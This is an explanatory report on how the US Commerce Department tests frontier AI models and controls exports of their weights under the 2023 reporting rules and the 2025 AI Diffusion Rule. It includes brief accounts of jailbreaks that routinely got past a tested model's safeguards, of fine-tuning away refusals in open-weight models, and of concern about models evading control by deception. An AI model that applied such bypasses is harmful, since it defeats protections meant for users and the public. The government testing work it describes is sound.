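# How the US Commerce Department reviews advanced AI models and treats their weights

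## Model weights and the Commerce offices that deal with them

The US Department of Commerce deals with the security risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, mainly through two offices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that developers submit voluntarily. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, and can bar a company from sending controlled technology abroad without a licence. The most obvious part of an AI model to send is its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. In June 2026 Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two models from the developer Anthropic, and in August the administration finalised a framework for reviewing models before release. As of December 2026 it had not published the framework, so the public could not see the terms of the review, including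 what they require for weights.

### What weights are

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations. The weights are the numbers that set how much each intermediate result counts. In a toy model with two inputs, a and b, the output might be 0.8a + 0.1b. The weights are 0.8 and 0.1, so a counts eight times as heavily as b.

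A model acquires its weights in training, from numerous examples and towards an objective that its developers specify, according to a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises on policy. The model's behaviour depends on its weights and its architecture, which is the plan of operations into which the weights fit. It also depends on the data and procedure that the developers used in training, but these are no longer needed once training ends. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review essay on the licence order against Anthropic, describes the weights and architecture together as the entire working model. Someone who has both needs suitable computers to run the model, but no further help from the developer.

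### Possession and use

Most people who use a frontier model do so through remote access. They type into a web page, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers send back answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, these users never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. A model that its developer offers only through remote access is a closed-weight model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, though its developer can still withhold the training data, the code or the documentation.

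Someone who holds a model's weights can change the model in ways a remote user cannot. They can, for instance, fine-tune it by training it a little further on new data. NTIA gives the example of adding text from a language or culture that the original training data left out. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights as less precise numbers, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models. All of these methods typically take far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. That also helps people with bad intentions, who can fine-tune away a model's safeguards, such as its trained refusals, and share the altered copy.

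The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, because anyone who has the weights can run it on a private machine or rented computers without sending the developer any data. Hospitals and banks may want this for confidentiality, but the developer then cannot watch for misuse. The developer cannot take the weights back either. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can go on sharing it. When the French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b, it used BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution.

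Users of closed models get round safeguards too, by "jailbreaking" (wording a request to get an answer the developer meant to prevent) or by fine-tuning through an API where the developer allows it. The developer can still moderate that use and cut off the account, which it cannot do with a downloaded copy. Holders of very large or heavily used models are more likely to run them in commercial data centres, which NTIA lists as one factor in whether legal measures such as takedown requests can work.

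Developers can also choose arrangements between the two extremes. They can give weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages so that problems show up before access widens. Staged release can be slow because research into a model's effects on society can take weeks, months or sometimes years. A company may also publish a base model but keep the consumer product built from it closed. Supporters of open release point to its benefits for smaller organizations. NTIA (2024) wrote that open-weight models make AI tools more available to small companies, researchers and nonprofits, because developers can build on earlier work.

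Distillation complicates the distinction between possessing a model's weights and using the model. A group sends a model very many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. No weights change hands, and the new model's weights are different, but it can gain some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, have extracted capabilities from its models this way. A developer can therefore keep its weights fully secure and still lose part of what makes them valuable. This point has entered the legal dispute over whether remote access to a model is itself an export.

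### The offices and their powers

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models under voluntary arrangements with their developers and has no power to compel them to take part.

BIS's legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorises the President to regulate exports of technologies and other items, and directs the President to do so primarily through Commerce. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, lists Commerce's main powers under ECRA. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, requires licences for them, and is solely responsible for investigating civil and criminal violations and enforcing the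 controls. BIS exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

In this field, NTIA studies a question, takes public comments and recommends a policy. It has no testing facilities like CAISI's and no power to license exports.

Under *Part 734* of the EAR, which sets the scope of the regulations, BIS alone determines whether they cover an item and which licence requirements then apply. A good result in a CAISI test therefore does not settle whether a developer needs an export licence. BIS's decisions also have no effect on other departments' programmes, such as the State Department's controls on weapons or the Treasury's sanctions.

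### What the export regulations cover

An exporter first determines whether it has an *item subject to the EAR*. "Item" means a commodity, software or technology. The regulations cover every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain controlled US content or derive from certain US technology. A laptop in an Ohio warehouse and a US-made laptop in Nairobi are both subject to the EAR. BIS has jurisdiction over both, but the exporter still has to check the rest of the regulations to find out whether either one needs a licence.

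The exclusion for published material matters most for AI. Unclassified technology or software generally falls outside the EAR once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for example by posting it on an open website. BIS still controls some encryption software after publication, as well as files that a machine tool or similar equipment can use directly to make a firearm. Results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish are also outside the EAR, but they become subject to it if the researchers or their company decide to keep them proprietary.

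BIS defines *technology* more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The blueprint of a jet engine is technology, while the engine itself is a commodity. Software means a collection of programs, which can be in source code or object code. *Source code* is the version that a programmer writes and reads, such as a page of Python. *Object code* is the version that a machine runs after another program has compiled the source code, such as the application file on a phone.

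Model weights don't fit neatly into this scheme, because they are neither instructions that a programmer wrote nor a compiled form of such instructions. BIS classified them as technology when it added them to its control list. This matters because some of the rules on dealing with foreigners inside the United States apply to technology and source code but not to object code.

### Exports, transfers and releases

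BIS counts physical shipments, electronic transmissions and, in some cases, conversations as exports. The examples below assume that the weights or code are subject to the EAR.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner | A company copies weights from a server in Virginia to one in Japan |
| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The company's Japanese branch copies the weights to a server in India |
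| In-country transfer | A change of end use or end user within one foreign country | The Japanese branch hands the weights to another firm in Japan |
| Release | Letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or passing either on in speech or writing | An engineer shows a visiting Brazilian colleague controlled source code on a screen |
| Deemed export | Releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A laboratory in San Francisco gives weights to an employee who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, which counts as an export to India |

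A *foreign person* is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees. The term also includes foreign governments and companies not organised under US law. Licence requirements for a deemed export depend on the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so they can differ for two colleagues in the same office.

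Sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout and the sender does not intentionally store it in any of a listed group of countries under US arms embargoes. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in many foreign data centres without exporting them. But a person who hands over the key, knowing that it will give someone access to controlled technology without the required authorisation, needs an authorisation comparable to the one for sending the technology itself.

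### Lists, licences and letters

To find out whether an export needs a licence, a company first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an *Export Control Classification Number* (ECCN), and BIS's guide to the list, *Part 738*, explains how to read it. BIS gave model weights the number 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology (D would mean software). The last three digits indicate the type of control and distinguish the entry from others. An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry is labelled EAR99. BIS also keeps a series of temporary numbers for items it wants to control while it works out a permanent classification.

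The entry gives the reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism. The company then looks up the destination in a chart of countries. An X under one of those reasons means the company needs a *licence*, which is BIS's authorisation for a particular export or other regulated activity. Some entries state their own requirements instead of using the chart. A *licence exception* is a standing permission in the regulations that lets a company go ahead without applying for a licence if it meets the stated conditions.

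In a hypothetical example from BIS, an exporter wants to send goods worth $10,000 to Chad. The chart shows an X for national security, so the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. One exception doesn't apply because it covers only shipments worth up to $5,000. The entry lists another as available, and the exporter checks its conditions before applying for a licence.

BIS can also require a licence based on who will use an item and for what, even if the item is not on the list. One way is through an *is-informed letter*, in which BIS tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a stated kind of transaction. According to BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*, the ground for such a notice is an unacceptable risk that someone will use the item for, or divert it to, a purpose specified in the regulations. The June 2026 Commerce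 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models was an is-informed letter.

In that order, Commerce cited a clause of BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The rule's general prohibition applies when an exporter knows that an item is meant for military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. A further paragraph lets BIS require a licence by notice where it sees an unacceptable risk of such use, regardless of what the exporter knew beforehand. The company can apply for a licence, but BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial.

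Changes that bind everyone go through rulemaking. An agency ordinarily publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues a final rule. With an *interim final rule*, it puts the rule into effect first and takes comments afterwards. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which created the entry for weights, was an interim final rule. A rule can also take effect before anyone has to comply with it. According to GAO, the framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but the general compliance date was 15 May, and compliance with some provisions was not required until January 2026.

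## Reporting duties, voluntary tests and the open-weights inquiry, 2023 to 2024

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required Commerce to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models and to study the risks and benefits of letting anyone download a model's weights. Following the order, Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute, which in 2024 began testing models by agreement with their developers. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the testing continued.

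### The reporting duty

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a potential *dual-use foundation model* or had shown an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model that met this definition was covered even if it had safeguards.

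A company may not know what a model can do until it has trained it. The order also set a test based on the amount of computation used in training. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

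Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections between machines in a single data centre. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a little under 12 days.

Developers of the models had to report, on an ongoing basis:

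- their current and planned training, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them;
- the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

One company can own a model's weights while another possesses them, for instance when a developer keeps its weights on a cloud company's servers. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any tests they had run for a few named dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to copy itself.

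Under Section 4.2, the government would learn who held model weights and how well those holders guarded them, but it would need some other power to act on that information. The section did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model, meet a security standard for weights, or hand any weights over.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Cold War-era law. It lets the president obtain information from companies by regulation or subpoena, including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. BIS already held this power by delegation under Executive Order 13603 of 2012.

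BIS had to explain why a power to survey industry covered the safety testing of chatbots. It argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software were already using AI and would need to build the most capable models into their products. In its view, the government therefore had to know how many companies were developing such models, whether the models were reliable enough for defence work, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also had to prepare for adversaries using similar models against the United States.

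The order's cloud computing provisions relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. They required Commerce to propose rules under which US cloud providers would report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. These provisions covered remote access to chips, where no hardware leaves the country.

### The survey and the proposed rule

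BIS first collected the information through a mandatory survey, which it issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would have applied to large computing clusters, though BIS raised the minimum connection speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

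For example, a company planning in April to start a large training run in September would have emailed BIS by 15 April. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to any follow-up question. After reporting once, a company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

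The questions were to cover the order's three subjects, including the ownership, possession and protection of weights. BIS added a fourth, open-ended subject covering other information on a model's safety and reliability, or on activities that raised national security concerns. The answers, including how each developer guarded its weights, would have been confidential, because the DPA forbids publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

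BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The 10^26 threshold was higher than the amount of computation used to train all or virtually all models then in use, so the rule would mainly apply to the next generation of models.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the thresholds' reliance on computing power in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024). About six weeks before the proposal, Commerce's own policy agency, NTIA, had pointed to a related weakness in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Only the older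 model was large enough to meet the order's size criterion. NTIA still thought computation was a reasonable first step for picking out models that deserved closer scrutiny, provided the government then looked at other factors.

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as a proposal that BIS had not finalised, based on a copy from mid-November. The order behind the rule was no longer in force two months later.

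### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Safety Institute sought information about frontier models through voluntary agreements with developers. On 29 August 2024, it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would jointly research ways to measure capabilities and risks and to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with the UK AI Safety Institute.

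The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They also did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all the frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST's announcement mentions access to models but not weights.

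### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK institutes published the results of two joint tests in 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Before each release, the institutes had access to the model for a limited period and gave the developer their findings. They published summaries about two to four weeks after release.

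The institutes ran separate but complementary tests of biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards. They questioned the models, had scientific experts probe them, and set them up as *agents*, connected to software tools so that they could work through tasks step by step. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the US cyber tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biological tests.

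None of this required access to the weights. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two institutes' technical report on o1, describes how the agents worked. The testers' software sent the model a prompt with the task, the available tools and a record of the steps so far. It turned the model's reply into a command, ran the command in a sealed-off virtual environment, and put the result into the next prompt. The US cyber test used 40 challenges from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt.

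The table gives the main scores from two NIST summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In each case, it compares the model with the best of several already available.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
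| UK: "apprentice"-level cyber tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improvement of AI models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

NIST's summary puts o1 at 36% on the apprentice-level tasks, but the technical report puts it at 46%, level with the best comparison model.

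On the US cyber challenges, Sonnet solved 13 out of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. o1 made the clearest advance, solving 18 of the same challenges, including three in cryptography that none of the other models solved. In biology, both models did about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice research questions. Sonnet was well below human experts in most instances, but it sometimes outperformed them when it had access to bioinformatics software. The UK institute did not publish its biological findings.

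The US institute tested Sonnet's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which worked in most cases. The UK institute also used some of its own and could routinely get around the safeguards. NIST noted that other models had shown the same vulnerability, and that a developer may have protections beyond those built into the model.

The institutes warn in their report on o1 that it should not be read as an indication that any system is safe or appropriate to release. They tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the public version's safeguards and had trouble using tools, a problem they partly fixed by adjusting their own software. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate what a user who spent more could achieve. They did not test how OpenAI or Anthropic protected their models' weights, a subject the reporting duty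 covered.

In October and November the two institutes and their counterpart in Singapore also tested an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks. NIST said the purpose was to learn how to run tests together rather than to produce new findings about the model.

### NTIA and marginal risk

Section 4.6 of the order required Commerce to consult the public on the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and to send the president a report with recommendations. NTIA opened the inquiry with a request for comment in February 2024, received 332 responses and published its report on 30 July.

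NTIA built its analysis on *marginal risk*, the additional risk that comes from making weights widely available. A risk had to meet three conditions to count:

- It is greater for dual-use foundation models with open weights than for those with closed weights.
- It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above what people can already do with the weights now in circulation.

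Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can explain how to build a certain computer virus. The risk fails the first condition if users of closed models can get the same explanation just as easily, the second if the explanation is on an ordinary website, and the third if a model that people have already downloaded can give it. NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

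The third condition exists because nobody can recall weights after release. Restrictions work best on models that have not been released, but most research covers models that have, so NTIA found the marginal risks hard to assess. It wrote in 2024 that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than information already on the internet, and that making such a weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It thought future models might be different, especially those trained on specialised or confidential data. It considered the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear, and thought phishing and other deception might be the most significant near-term use.

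### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA weighed three policies. The government could *restrict* open weights by banning their release, controlling their export, reviewing models before release or requiring developers to widen access in stages. This could keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and make it harder for rival countries to build on American models. But it would also hinder outside research, including safety research, and could push investment and talent abroad. The risks would persist if other countries kept releasing comparable models. A restriction based on size would also miss some existing harms, such as the sexual abuse imagery people were already making with open models far below the order's size criterion. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts had held for open-source software.

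At the other extreme, the government could *accept or promote openness*, by leaving the matter to the market or by offering subsidies and favourable purchasing rules. This would burden developers least and help small companies and academics. It would also make the government less able to foresee dangers or prepare for them.

NTIA chose the middle course of monitoring the risks and building the capacity to respond. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In its fact sheet, NTIA limited its advice against restriction to "currently available systems".

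The proposed monitoring had three stages: collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks substantially outweigh the benefits. NTIA illustrated this with a grid for a model that helps someone make a weapon, based on how much training the person would need and how hard the materials were to obtain. If making the weapon took a specialised doctorate and materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could make it with materials that any specialist supplier could sell freely, the government should consider restricting the weights or the materials.

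Monitoring open models also meant watching closed ones, because open models tend to reach the same capabilities months or years later. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". It wanted the government to encourage audits of the most advanced closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. It also recommended criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers release the weights.

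The main objection is that by the time the government has proof that an open model is dangerous, people may already have downloaded it. NTIA acknowledged this problem, writing that evidence to justify a restriction "might arise only after" the models had been released.

If a dangerous capability appears first in a closed model, the government has some warning before open models gain it. That warning is useful only if the government can examine the closed model early and act before open models catch up, and there is no such warning if an open model gains the capability first. NTIA wrote that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks. Its case for waiting therefore depended on the government building that capacity in time and receiving a steady supply of information about closed models. In 2024 that information came from the reporting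 duty and the voluntary tests.

### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked the order through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation ended Commerce's instruction to make developers report on their training runs, their tests and the custody of their weights. Commerce could in principle still have sent out surveys, because the DPA's power to demand information was older than the order and did not depend on it.

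The testing outlasted the order because it was based on agreements with the companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the model testing at CAISI, as the institute is now called, to the process the Biden administration established. NTIA's report, which was not binding, had already gone to the president.

The revocation also left BIS's export-control powers intact. A week earlier, BIS had used them to issue the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

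## An export licence for model weights, January 2025 to May 2026

In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, BIS put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send those weights to any country, with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 partners such as Japan and Germany. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the rule was still in the regulations, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it.

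The law firm Steptoe describes these as the first export controls on model weights. Much of the rule concerned advanced chips, which also needed a licence worldwide and which most countries could import only up to a limit. BIS meant the two controls to work together, since someone could otherwise get around the chip controls by obtaining an advanced model's weights, or around the weight controls by obtaining the thousands of chips needed to train a comparable model.

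### The threshold and how to count towards it

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the parameters, or weights, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. It defined parameters as any values a model learns in training. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) points out that the entry did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code. BIS thought it could leave these out because developers often publish them and outsiders may find them much easier to reconstruct than the weights.

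The 2023 executive order had also used 10^26 as the threshold for its reporting requirement. BIS did not carry over the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data. It saw no point in controlling models below 10^26, because companies already stored those models' weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

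The entry explained how to count operations with the example of a very simple model, a single layer in which every input connects to every output. Each connection has one weight, so a layer with I inputs and O outputs has N = I × O weights. For each piece of training data:

- In the *forward pass*, the model turns the input into an output. It multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight, or 2N.
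- In the *backward pass*, the training program works out how to adjust the weights. This takes twice as much arithmetic, or 4N.
- Both passes together take 6N operations, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND.

A language model's training data consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens.

| Model | Calculation | Operations | Result |
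|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | about 3.6 × 10^25 | Below the threshold |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) | about 1.2 × 10^26 | Above it, so controlled if the model is closed |

The 6ND estimate counts every parameter as used for every token. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the estimate is too high for them.

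Developers had to include fine-tuning in the count, but not the work of collecting and cleaning data. Another provision affected distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too.

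Suppose a developer trains a model of 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, 1.5 trillion of which are unpublished answers from the closed trillion-parameter model in the table. Training the smaller model takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold. But the developer must add 1.2 × 10^26 for training the closed model and about 3 × 10^24 for generating the answers. The total is 1.35 × 10^26, so the smaller model is controlled. A developer that distilled a competitor's model would have had to find out or guess how much computation the competitor used.

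### Open models and weaker closed models

The entry excluded published weights, as the EAR generally excludes published material. BIS also judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and considered the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. The government would keep monitoring the risks, as NTIA had recommended in 2024.

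Because of the exclusion, a developer needed a licence to send closed weights to a single company in Brazil, but not to post the same weights on the internet. The rule's security guidelines, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, expressly leave developers free to publish weights intentionally. Developers of the best closed models had a commercial reason not to, since publishing the weights would have given away their main product.

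Companies could also train an open model further and keep the result closed. The new weights stayed outside the control if the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the computation needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) This limit applied only if the total reached 10^26 operations. For example, a company could add 2.4 × 10^25 operations to an open model that had taken 8 × 10^25 and remain outside the control, despite a total of 1.04 × 10^26. If it added 3 × 10^25, it would generally need a licence to export the new weights.

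A second exclusion covered closed models that were weaker than the best open model. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert a closed model's weights if they could download a better model. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to produce a model as capable as the best open one. Capability was judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks.

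The threshold could therefore "float upwards", as the National Law Review puts it, as open models improved. If matching the best open model required 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. The threshold was not meant to fall when training methods became more efficient.

A developer could classify its own model using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if they published any. It could also ask BIS for a classification. Without such help, a developer would have had to do substantial research to estimate the figure.

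### Who could receive the weights

The main way to send weights abroad without applying for a licence was *licence exception AIA* (Artificial Intelligence Authorization). It was for companies headquartered in the United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden or Taiwan. A company's ultimate parent also had to be headquartered in one of these places.

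| Recipient | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A German company storing the weights in Germany | No licence needed if the storage meets the security conditions |
| A German company storing the weights in Brazil | No licence needed if the storage meets the security conditions |
| A German company storing the weights in China | Exception not available, so a licence is needed |
| An Indian company in India | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
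| The German subsidiary of an Indian company | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

The exception did not allow storage in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes, which include China. BIS defended the presumption of denial on the grounds that weights are easy to copy and that further copying would be hard to stop after a single diversion. A terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights could have permanent access to everything the model can do.

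The rule waived the licence for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies from the listed places. A laboratory in San Francisco could therefore let an Indian engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights, but it would have needed a licence to send the weights to a company in India.

BIS placed no new restrictions on remote access. The Indian company in the table was unlikely to get a licence for the weights, but it could use the same model through an app or API. BIS wanted people around the world to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places.

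### Weights trained outside the United States

The control also covered some weights that had never been in the United States, through a *foreign direct product rule*, which extends the EAR to foreign-made items produced with certain US technology or equipment. The rule treated a data centre as a factory, its advanced chips and servers as major components, and the weights as its product. The weights were subject to the EAR if a component such as a chip was on a specified list and was itself subject to the EAR.

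Suppose a French company trained a closed model above the threshold in Paris, on chips subject to the EAR. It would have needed a BIS licence to send the weights to an Indian company, even if no American had worked on the model. It could not have avoided the requirement by doing the last round of fine-tuning on other hardware. It could still have used the exception to send the weights to a company in Japan.

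BIS argued that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. The control did not apply to weights that a foreign developer trained entirely on hardware not subject to the EAR.

### Security conditions and cloud providers

A recipient under the exception had to store the weights in a facility that met three sets of security guidelines. Data centre operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet them. According to the text in AGORA, the conditions included:

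- **Buildings and audits:** The facility had to meet the standards for FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the federal programme for approving cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could have no windows. The operator needed round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.
- **Storage and access:** The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to monitor and limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights, directly or indirectly.
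- **Staff:** The operator had to vet people before giving them unescorted access, and run a programme against insider threats. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country could not have such access.

If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator could offer only a narrow, well-defined API there, such as one for querying the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it in six months requires about 127 kilobytes per second, which is slow for an internet connection, so for a model of this size the condition affected any interface that could send data at that speed or faster.

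The 2023 order had only required companies to report how they protected their weights. The new rule set a standard for that protection, but mainly for weights stored abroad. A developer that kept its weights in the United States did not have to meet the standard unless it had accepted the same conditions under BIS's separate approval programme for data centres.

BIS also added a *red flag*, or warning sign of a possible violation, to its guidance for exporters. The flag applied when a cloud provider helped train a model above the threshold for a customer that was headquartered, or had a parent headquartered, outside the listed places. For example, a provider might hand over the weights inside the United States to the US subsidiary of an Indian company, which could then send them to its parent in India.

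In such a case the cloud provider had to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that one was needed. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding and abetting a violation. The 2023 order had instead proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers to the government.

### How well a computation threshold works

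BIS called the amount of training computation "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Research had found that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used. A computation threshold is also practical because developers set a computation budget before training, so they can tell early on whether the finished model will need a licence. They can calculate the amount from their own records, without BIS having to test the model first.

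Computation predicts performance less reliably when two models use different designs or training methods. BIS noted that the two go together "given a fixed model architecture". It also acknowledged that developers of closed models got more capability out of the same computation through advances they kept secret. In NTIA's example, Llama 3 8B beat a much larger predecessor on several benchmarks. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could become as dangerous as those BIS wanted to control.

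The total also does not measure what a model is good at. A model trained mainly on DNA sequences could be dangerous at a small fraction of 10^26 operations, which is why the 2023 order had a separate threshold for such models. A general chatbot above 10^26 might be little help with weapons. And the total leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. Users can get better results from the same weights by letting the model work longer on a problem or make more attempts.

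BIS was open to replacing the threshold if better measures became available. The exclusion for weaker closed models already relied partly on benchmark results, but it converted them back into numbers of operations. Testing each model for dangerous capabilities would have addressed the risk more directly, but the government would have needed access to closed models before export and a way to decide which results were bad enough to justify a licence.

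### The arguments for and against the rule

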